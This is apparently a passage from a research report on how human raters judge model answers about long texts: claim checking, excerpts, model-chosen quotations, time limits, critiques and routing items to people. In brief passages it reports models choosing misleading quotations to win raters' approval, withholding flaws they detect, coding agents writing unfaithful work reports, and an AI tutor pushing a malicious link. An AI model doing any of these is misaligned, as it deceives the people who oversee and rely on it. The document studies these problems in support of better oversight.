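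*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used annotators who had read each novel several times, and they still needed about ten minutes to decide whether an invented backstory for a character was consistent with the book. Recruiting people who have already read a text is also practical only for texts that people choose to read. All but one of the 26 books in FABLES were fiction, much of it romance, fantasy and thrillers. For a folder of contracts, the closest equivalent would be the lawyers who worked on them, and there may be only two or three.

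### Checking fewer claims

Checking only some of the claims takes less work. Krishna and colleagues tested this on shorter inputs, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories, which average about 5,200 words, and biomedical articles, which average about 3,100. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, and three judged it piece by piece, with most pieces about the length of a clause.

Raters agreed much more closely when they judged the summaries piece by piece. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Part of the drop comes from averaging many verdicts, which cancels out independent errors. The closer agreement doesn't show that the piecewise scores were more accurate, since raters who share a misunderstanding would also agree. On average, both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the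 same order.

The researchers then recomputed the scores from a random half of each summary's pieces and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so checking half the pieces would give the same preference as checking all of them in roughly 89% to 95% of pairs. The spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. Two answers from the same policy are probably closer in quality than the summaries in this study, so agreement would be lower for training pairs.

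Sampling works poorly when errors are rare. If a summary contains one false claim, a rater who checks half the claims misses it half the time. Krishna and colleagues mentioned this limitation but thought it did not yet apply, because the systems of 2023 made so many errors. In FABLES, summaries by Claude 3 Opus averaged 23 claims, of which 2.1% were unfaithful, or about one for every two summaries.

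Krishna and colleagues also tried to speed up checking by highlighting the source passages relevant to each piece of a summary. Raters, who still had the full document, had to spot errors the researchers had planted. They were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers picked the passages by hand. Highlights saved time on the first five pieces of a summary, but raters soon knew the text well enough not to need them. Nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole document anyway.

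### Models as claim checkers

Human checking in FABLES cost $40 per summary, too much for routine use in training, so Kim and colleagues also tried models as raters. (LongReward, which belongs with the model judges, checks statements in a similar way.) The test covered seven of the books and 723 claims, of which human raters had marked 69 as unfaithful. A model that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time but catch no errors. The researchers therefore reported an F1 score for the unfaithful claims, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the model flags):

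F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model rater | Evidence it received | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | none | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | five passages found by keyword search | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | quotations chosen by human raters | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | the whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | the whole book | 58.2 |

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 58.2 would mean missing 29 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagging 29 faithful ones. Checking claims against quotations worked less well than checking them against the whole book, although people who knew the book had picked the quotations as evidence. The quotations were short and often contained "she" or "he" where the claim had a name. When a summary describes something that never happens, the book may contain no sentence that contradicts it.

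These models date from early 2024, and a harder test called NoCha shows some of the progress since then. To build it, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues had readers of 67 novels write 1,001 pairs of almost identical claims, one true and one false (*One Thousand and One Pairs*, 2024). One pair concerns an object in *The Tainted Cup* that is mistaken for a key but is actually a cure for a poison. The true claim is that an expert cannot work out which kind of portal it opens, and the false one is that she can. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

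GPT-4o did best in 2024, with 55.8%. New readers who checked 152 single claims got 97.4% right, which would be about 95% of pairs if their errors were independent. Annotators examined some of the pairs and found that nearly half required reasoning over the whole book. The models averaged 41.6% on those. In February 2025, *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) listed OpenAI's o1-preview as the leader at 67.4%. In August 2025, Yu and colleagues described the public part of the test as "largely conquered", but that part consists of out-of-copyright classics, which models have probably seen in training along with plenty of commentary. On Yu and colleagues' own test of invented backstories, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 from memory and 60.7 with retrieved passages, compared with 81.7 for people.

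Model raters tend to err by accepting false claims. One small model that Pham and colleagues trained to check claims misjudged 97 false claims but only 37 true ones. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) generated new summaries of 22 of the FABLES books and had models check one claim at a time against the whole book. GPT-4.1 Mini caught 17.7% of the unsupported claims, and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31.2%.

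Their own system caught 70.8% by using the summary tree. For each claim in the final summary, a model picks out relevant sentences from the summaries one level down and gives a verdict. It then moves down to the texts behind those summaries, and continues until it reaches the book or finds no support three times in a row. Like a human rater tracing a claim down the tree, the system relies on the intermediate summaries.

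These error rates have a large effect on preference labels. Suppose two summaries have 20 claims each, with one unsupported claim in the first and four in the second. If its errors are independent, GPT-4.1 Mini, which also rejected 1.3% of supported claims, would score the better summary higher in 47% of such pairs, lower in 16%, and the same in 37%. If a coin toss settles ties, its labels would be correct 66% of the time. The tree-tracing system, which rejected 3.6% of supported claims, would be correct about 90% of the time.

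Newer models seem to have more trouble finding the evidence than judging it. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered all 176 questions about long fiction when given the right chapter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one. With ordinary retrieval, both answered 17.6% correctly. The search is even harder when a claim describes an invented event, because there may be no relevant chapter to find.

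Specialized checkers can do well on other kinds of input. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports by AI coding agents on their own work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them. Its detector reached an F1 of 88.9 on such claims, against 67.9 for a simpler method. This result may not carry over to novels, since claims about code may be easier to verify than claims about a character's motives.

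### Omissions, emphasis and themes

Even a perfect claim checker would measure only whether the statements in an answer are true. The raters in FABLES also commented on what the summaries lacked, and these comments give a different assessment of the summaries than the claim scores do.

| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized as vague |
|---|---|---|---|
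| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 38.5% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 38.5% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same claim score, but raters complained of omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral had the lowest claim score but no more omissions than GPT-4. Between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries left out key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each omitted a crucial character from 23% of their summaries.

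Raters marked down at least one claim in all but four of the 130 summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two of the four, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral wrote one each. Raters criticized these three models for vagueness most often. Claude 3 Opus, by far the most faithful model overall, wrote none of the four. Four summaries are too few to prove anything, but vague claims are hard to get wrong, so a rule that requires every claim to pass could reward vagueness.

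*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports a similar result. A model judge gave GPT-5's summaries 4.96 for faithfulness and a terser system's summaries 4.99. Human raters scored GPT-5 higher on faithfulness, and gave it 4.48 for completeness, compared with 2.77 for the terser system. A preference label based on the judge's faithfulness scores would have favored the terser summaries, which left out much more.

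Checking claims one by one also misses problems with emphasis and chronology, because each claim can be true on its own. At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the end of the book, and raters found problems with the order of events in a third of them. Claims about themes can be hard to prove. One rater could tell at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", but had trouble finding a quotation to support that judgment.

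The raters noticed these faults because they had read the books. Someone who only searched for each claim would have missed most of them.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* describes the reverse check, in which a model extracts claims from the source and looks for each one in the summary. This can reveal what a summary omits when the source is an article of 14 to 22 claims. But if each of the 200 passages of a typical novel yielded only 15 claims, the list would have 3,000 entries, and a good summary of 25 claims would leave out more than 99% of them. The check would need a way to identify which claims matter. Pyramid, an older method for short texts, weights each fact by how many human-written summaries include it, but using it on a novel would require summaries from several people who had read the whole book.

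## Rating from excerpts, quotations or a few minutes of reading

People who have already read the input are hard to find, so most raters judge an answer after seeing only part of it. Developers can show raters an excerpt chosen at random or by a fixed rule, show them quotations the model chose to support its answer, or give them a few minutes with the whole text. Raters also need instructions for handling claims they can't confirm or refute from what they have seen. Those instructions largely determine whether raters err by accepting false claims or by rejecting true ones.

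### What a random excerpt reveals

Suppose a rater sees a random share f of the text. If one passage is enough to refute a false claim, the rater sees it with probability f. If it takes two separate passages, the rater sees both with probability about f². The table uses f = 0.3. Its last column is for a rater who compares two answers that differ only in one false claim, and who picks at random when the excerpt doesn't expose it.

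| Passages needed to refute the claim | Chance of seeing them all | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 9% | 55% |
| 3 | 3% | 51% |

Reading 30% of a 90,000-word novel takes nearly two hours, and the resulting rating still depends largely on chance. To have a 90% chance of seeing both of two necessary passages, the rater would need to read 95% of the book.

The f² figure assumes that the excerpt consists of many short pieces from all over the text. If it is one continuous block, neighboring passages usually appear together, but passages more than 30% of the book apart never do. For example, a rater would never see both a clue in the second chapter of a mystery and its explanation in the last.

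Some questions need more text than any excerpt of this size contains. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens. People who had read a whole text estimated how much of it each question required. They answered at least a third 22% of the time for the easier questions and 26% for the harder ones. These estimates are rough, since the readers agreed with each other only slightly better than chance.

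Developers also have to tell raters how to treat the 70% of the text they haven't seen. If raters accept everything the excerpt doesn't contradict, they will accept 70% of the false claims that a single passage could refute (the false positive rate). If they accept only what the excerpt confirms, they will accept no false claims but will reject 70% of the true claims that rest on a single passage.

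An experiment at DeepMind shows how serious the drawbacks of the strict instruction can be. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) paired correct answers to 115 search-engine questions with evidence chosen in different ways. They told raters to reject an answer if they needed any further information to be convinced.

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Answers accepted |
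|---|---|
| A random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence most similar to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| A passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

The answers were the same in every row. The passages people chose were typically whole paragraphs, so their advantage over a single sentence may come partly from their length.

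### Searching for the relevant passage

The third row of that table is a simple form of retrieval, in which a program ranks passages by similarity to a claim and shows the rater the top few. For plain facts, this works much better than a random excerpt. In the inquiry report, a search would probably find the passage with the true date of the engineer's warning, even if the rater saw only 1% of the text.

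Retrieval helps much less with invented events, because no passage describes them. The search still returns other passages about the same people, and the rater can't tell whether the event is invented or the search missed the right page.

True claims that something never happened are just as hard to confirm. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which a rater could confirm only by checking every president's occupation. A false claim of this sort is easier to check, because a single counterexample refutes it and a search may well find one.

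Pang and colleagues gave small language models 300 words of retrieved text per question. The best model answered 55.4% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 43.3% when given only the question and the options. Using the correct answer as the search query, which is impossible in practice, raised the best score to 78.3%. People who read the whole text scored 93.5%. Models of that period were poor at reading comprehension, so missing text explains only part of the gap between their scores and people's.

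Stronger models can do well on retrieved passages, but they use far more text than a rater would want to read. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on questions about very long inputs. Two did better with 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages than with the input itself, cut to 128,000 tokens where necessary. A person would need about 100 minutes to read 32,000 tokens.

### Quotations chosen by the model

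In 2021 and 2022, two laboratories had models find the evidence and show it to raters. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages and write an answer that cited them. Raters took about ten minutes to compare two such answers to the same question.

In the full procedure, the rater read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on unsupported content, usefulness and coherence, then gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, everything except the verdict was optional in 90% of tasks, and only the verdict was used for training.

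Nakano and colleagues had raters count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not ask raters to research the question themselves. The researchers expected labels of support to be more consistent than labels of truth. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. If one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer, that counted as half an agreement. The researchers also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

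Menick and colleagues used a stricter version for their model, GopherCite. GopherCite backed each answer with one quotation, which the software could force it to copy word for word. The rater saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page it came from. The instructions described the model as untrustworthy and warned that an answer might be a deliberate lie, but told raters to assume that Wikipedia was always correct and to use no outside information.

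The rater marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation fully supported it, then chose the better answer. If both answers passed, the rater could prefer one because it required less reading. The researchers admitted only raters who agreed with their own judgments at least 85% of the time, and 24 of the first 100 candidates qualified. Because this agreement was an entry requirement, it can't be compared with WebGPT's 74%.

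Both teams warned that a model could choose misleading quotations. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gave models an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if these did not fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept a question's implicit assumptions.

This could happen with the inquiry report. Suppose page 40 records the chairman's testimony that the board received no warning, and page 700 concludes that he was lying. A model could claim that the board was never warned and quote page 40 exactly as support. A rater who trusts the report and reads only the quoted passage would probably accept the claim, even after checking that the quotation is genuine.

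GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, show how often a supported answer can be false. Raters accepted 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported, but when raters compared the answers with trusted ones, they judged only 22.4% to be true. Even if every true answer was among those accepted, at least 62% of the accepted answers were false. One of them stated that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with the company's slogan quoted as evidence. This matters less when the rater only has to decide what a document supports, but a quotation can still mislead, because a document can contain jokes, lies and statements that are corrected later in the text.

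### Do quotations make ratings more accurate?

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested quotations picked by people fairly directly in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. All of them could search the story, and some also saw short quotations supporting each answer. Writers who had read the whole story chose these quotations and earned bonuses for persuading judges, with a larger bonus when their answer was wrong.

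Without quotations, workers were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. With quotations, they were right 72.3% to 74.0% of the time. Quotations helped even though half supported a wrong answer. But each additional quotation also made workers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

These workers always saw evidence for the right answer as well as the wrong one. A rater comparing two model answers sees evidence for both sides only if the answers disagree. If both wrongly claim that the board was never warned, neither will quote the passage on page 700 that shows it was.

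Who selects the evidence may matter too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors, using either the full document or passages found by a keyword search. Those given passages judged about as well in less time. The search, however, was not trained to win raters' approval, as a model choosing the evidence might be. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources tended to make people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

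Other results suggest that visible evidence can make an answer more believable without making the rater more careful. In *HoT* (2025), people had up to two minutes to check answers in which the supporting facts were highlighted. They took 47 seconds on average, nearly 25% less than without highlights, but the highlights also made them more inclined to accept answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people reported trusting an answer more when it had citations.

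*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated automatically extracted evidence 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness. One said that evidence containing keywords from the question and answer "feels more trustworthy". But matching words are a poor guide on difficult questions. Pang and colleagues calculated that always choosing the option whose words appear most in the text would be right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

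These studies provide good evidence that quotations save time, but weaker evidence that ratings based on them are accurate. The evidence for accuracy is strongest when a neutral search or both sides of a dispute supply the passages, and WebGPT and GopherCite used neither method.

### Forty-five seconds with a short story

A time limit lets the rater choose what to read. Pang and colleagues used one to find out which of their questions required more than skimming. Each reader first studied the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds with the text and another 5 seconds to answer. The instructions were to skim, search for keywords and guess when unsure.

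These readers were right 48.2% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search better, although the researchers also dropped some of the less accurate readers. Without a time limit, the majority answer from three new readers was right 93.5% of the time, and individual readers in the main collection matched the gold label 91.2% of the time.

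Guessing makes the timed figure look better than it is. If a reader either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

where k is the share of answers the reader knows. An accuracy of 48.2% gives k = 0.31. With only two options, as in a preference label, the same reader would be right about 65% of the time (0.31 + 0.69/2). This is in the same range as Parrish and colleagues' workers without quotations, who had twice as long. Those researchers also tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found little difference. (Wen and colleagues later gave raters three minutes, in an experiment that belongs with reward models that do not read the input.)

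Timed readers did much better when one search was enough to find the answer. They were right 83.8% of the time on check questions that the researchers wrote to be answered this way, such as who spoke a particular line. The writers of the main questions earned a bonus whenever most timed readers answered wrong, so the timed readers' score of 48.2% on those questions is probably lower than a rater would get on ordinary ones.

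The time limit also saved less work than one might expect. Readers without a limit spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions, or at most three minutes per question. Timed readers spent about 70 seconds per question, including reading the question and options. For texts this short, it seems better to have one person read the whole text and answer many questions. QuALITY's texts also suit experiments on debate, because researchers can have some people read them in full.

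### Fifteen minutes with a much longer text

Bai and colleagues tested people on much longer inputs. Their 503 four-option questions cover documents, code, tables and other material with a median length of 54,000 words. Twenty-four reviewers with suitable academic backgrounds tried to answer the questions. They could search the files, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know". The last column below shows how much of a median-length input someone reading 240 words a minute could read in the median time.

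| Task | Median words | Accuracy | Median minutes | Share readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 51,000 | 55% | 8.9 | 4% |
| Questions on several documents | 34,000 | 36% | 6.1 | 4% |
| Learning from a manual, vocabulary book or examples | 71,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 3% |
| Dialogue histories | 25,000 | 79% | 8.2 | 8% |
| Code repositories | 167,000 | 44% | 6.4 | 1% |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 49,000 | 73% | 6.4 | 3% |

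Reading a random 4% of a document would raise accuracy from 25% to only 28% on questions that depend on a single passage. The reviewers reached 55% on single documents, so their searches were much more effective than random reading.

Reviewers did worst when they had to combine documents, answering 22% of questions correctly both for sets of academic papers and for sets of government reports, slightly below chance. This fits the lower odds of finding two necessary passages rather than one, but reviewers also spent only about six minutes on these questions and received the same fee however long they took. Some categories are small. The 79% for dialogue histories is based on 39 questions, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

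Accuracy was higher on inputs over 128,000 words (53.7%) than on those under 32,000 (47.2%). The mix of tasks differs between the two groups, so length could still lower accuracy.

Some features of Bai and colleagues' test lower the scores and others raise them. If a reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, it went back to its writer to be made harder, and writers earned more for difficult questions. Raters would probably do better on questions nobody had selected for difficulty. But the four options gave reviewers words to search for and guaranteed that one answer was right. A rater comparing two summaries has no guarantee that either is right, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a rater notices omissions.

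Overall accuracy also depends on how to score the 8.2% of questions on which reviewers gave up. It is 53.7% if these count as wrong, 55.7% if each gets the quarter-point expected from a guess, and 58.5% if they are left out. Reviewers chose a wrong answer on about 38% of questions, more than four times as often as they gave up. This suggests that letting raters skip the pairs they can't judge would not remove most errors from preference labels. However, these reviewers could give up only after 15 minutes, and most answered well before then, so they might have skipped more questions if they had been allowed to from the start.

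## Giving raters model-written critiques, evidence and verdicts

A quotation shows raters where to look but leaves the judgment to them. Developers can also have a model supply part of the judgment by listing an answer's possible flaws, reasoning from the evidence or stating a verdict. This can lead raters to flaws they would have missed, but it can also cause over-reliance, where raters accept the model's help when it is wrong and do worse than they would alone.

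### What the rater can still check

| What the rater sees | What the rater can check | What the rater has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible flaws | Whether each flaw is real | That the list includes the serious flaws |
| Selected quotations | Whether they are genuine and relevant | That nothing elsewhere contradicts them |
| Quotations with reasoning | Also whether the conclusion follows | The same |
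| A verdict | Nothing | The whole judgment |
| A confidence figure | Nothing, for a single answer | That such figures have matched the model's accuracy |
| Answers to subquestions | Each answer separately | That the subquestions cover the original question |

Critiques are especially useful for catching omissions, because a rater reading only the summary doesn't know what to search for. If a critique cites page 812 to show that a summary of the 900-page inquiry report omits the destroyed warning, the rater can confirm the omission in a minute. Critiques help less with invented claims, because the rater still has to check that nothing in the report supports the claim.

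Developers can test a model's stated confidence only over many answers with gold labels. The confidence is calibrated if the model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%, and likewise at other levels. With subquestions, a rater might confirm ten answers about dates and names without noticing that none of the questions concerns the destroyed warning.

### Critiques of topic summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) is the main early test of critiques. It fine-tuned language models on human-written examples to summarize one aspect of a text and to point out a flaw in such a summary. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique notes that the kingdom is in a video game.

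In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary. The texts ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or about 6 to 12 minutes of reading, and raters were to read only as much as they needed. Some raters also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

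Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without critiques, and gave the summaries an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor. The increase was largest for omissions and modest for inaccuracies.

Raters might also report more flaws because they accept false critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries and record the hard-to-spot flaw they had planted in each. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the flaws reported without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those reported with them. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from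 about 0.23 to 0.39.

A reward model needs comparisons, and the results for those were weaker. The researchers had first tried showing critiques to raters who compared answers, using the judgment of five unaided raters as the gold label. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques gave only a small improvement that could have been chance. A longer list of minor flaws doesn't necessarily change which of two answers is better. Better critics might help more with comparisons, but the 2022 results do not establish that model-written critiques improve preference labels.

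### Flaws the model detects but does not mention

Raters might take a short list of critiques as a sign that an answer is sound. This is safe only if the model's critiques mention the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested whether they do, using a model trained both to write critiques and to estimate the probability that a summary has any flaw.

The researchers used two methods to choose between two model-written summaries on the same topic. In the first, they took the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers took the summary with the less severe flaw. People then judged the quality of the chosen summaries.

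The probability estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. The researchers concluded that models can hold relevant information that they do not put into critiques. But they also noted that the gap might exist because the estimates reflect a writing style typical of people whose summaries have more flaws. On artificial tasks, critiques did worse than the estimates on logic puzzles but better on addition and on questions about short texts.

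### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared many forms of help for raters on one task. The raters decided whether single sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models were accurate. The full set had 1,918 sentences, with gold labels decided by majority vote among three trained fact-checkers.

The helper was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict. The helper was right on 87.7% of sentences, while individual raters without its help were right on 75.1%.

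The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the helper's output. The table covers the 280 sentences where the helper's confidence was 62% or lower. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from unaided raters.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Helper right | Helper wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
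| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |

When the helper was wrong, showing raters its verdict together with reasoning or a confidence figure made them less accurate. Repeated warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent this, and a bonus for accurate ratings, equal to an hour's pay, did not reduce over-reliance. Showing raters two full outputs with opposite verdicts, a small form of debate, avoided over-reliance but left overall accuracy at 64.9%.

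Quotations without conclusions were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.023, which is modest evidence for the best of nine comparisons. When the researchers repeated the test with raters who had more practice, unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output with confidence now lowered overall accuracy to 70.0%. Help that works for new raters may therefore stop working as they improve.

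### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two other forms of help on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long stories and deceptive AI behavior. Both came from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one, the model gave raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

In the other condition it divided the question into about nine subtasks, proposed an answer to each, and asked the rater for input wherever its confidence was below 80%. It then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers gave help only on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. GPT-5-mini alone answered 37.7% of them correctly.

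| Help shown | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing the model's top two answers raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it does not meet this report's stricter definition because raters did no worse than without help. The 12.1-point difference between the two gains is also uncertain, since the researchers' confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points. Still, raters adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong, not much less than the 77% when it was right.

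With subtasks, the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions in the test. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found clearer signs of harm. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items. Raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and without confidence figures to discourage them from just picking the model's top answer. With this help, the accuracy of a three-person vote fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. With subtasks prepared by Gemini, accuracy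 fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on items it got right.

These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the changes. The helpers also lacked the web search that the benchmark models had on some tasks, so raters did not always see the answer the researchers used to decide whether the model was right.

### Higher accuracy with more shared errors

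Whether help improves labels overall depends on how often the model is right. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the rater's accuracy where the model is right, and w the rater's accuracy where it is wrong. Then

label accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

On the 280 sentences in Jain and colleagues, a was 0.605. For raters without help, the formula gives 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5, or about 67%. With quotations, reasoning and a verdict, r was 86% and overall accuracy was 69.8%, so w must have been about 45%. The help thus added 14.7 points where the helper was right and took away about 16.5 where it was wrong. It raises overall accuracy whenever

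a × 14.7 > (1 − a) × 16.5

which is true if the helper is right more than 53% of the time. At 60.5%, the labels improve slightly, although the rater corrects fewer of the helper's errors.

Based on the same figures, the helper would be right on 605 of 1,000 such sentences and wrong on 395. Unaided raters would make about 174 errors where the helper was right and 152 where it was wrong, so 47% of their errors would be on sentences the helper also got wrong. With the helper's verdict and reasoning, they would make 85 and 217, raising that share to 72%. The table gives the same calculation for the other studies.

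| Study and help | Label accuracy | Share of rater errors on items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 67% | 47% |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations | 73% | 53% |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 72% |
| Xu and colleagues, no help | 28% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues, top two answers | 38% | 76% |
| Shi and colleagues, no help | 62.5% | 59% |
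| Shi and colleagues, three Sonnet answers | 61.7% | 72% |

The sentence task has only two possible labels, so when a rater and the helper are both wrong, they have given the same answer. Asking more raters won't correct these errors if they all see the same misleading verdict. Developers who measure only overall accuracy would see a small improvement and miss the shared errors.

The problem is easier to overlook when the helper is stronger. If the helper were right 95% of the time and r and w stayed the same, raters who saw its verdict and reasoning would be right 84% of the time, compared with 71% without help. The help would look very successful, but the assisted raters would be 11 points less accurate than the helper's verdict alone.

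### Sending only some items to people

If a model is usually more accurate than the rater, developers can use its verdict for most items and ask a person only about the doubtful ones. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. Jain and colleagues kept the model's verdict on every sentence where its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of several human raters for the other 280 sentences.

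| Sentences | Number | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of unaided human vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | not used |
| Confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The combined accuracy is (1,638 × 92.4 + 280 × 71.3) / 1,918 = 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. When the human raters saw quotations, their majority vote was 84.5% accurate on the doubtful sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that increase may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part in this one. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably makes the combined figures somewhat too high.

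Sending items to people when the model's confidence falls below a threshold works only if people are more accurate than the model on those items. The model's confidence therefore has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which items to send to people.

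Xu and colleagues ran into this difficulty. On their full test set of 952 questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 49.9% of the time. The raters got 85 questions right that the model got wrong, so choosing correctly between the two on every question would have given 77.8%. The best routing rule sent only nine of those 85 questions to the raters and reached 69.3%. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

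Shi and colleagues tried more elaborate routing rules, which did no better. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the rules that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. But on 12.7% of all items, unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so they could have corrected more than a third of Sonnet's errors. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's, so a second model would be a poorer source of corrections than a person.

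*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites consistent evidence from a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. It therefore makes sense to send people only the items where they are stronger, but the routing results show how hard those items are to identify.

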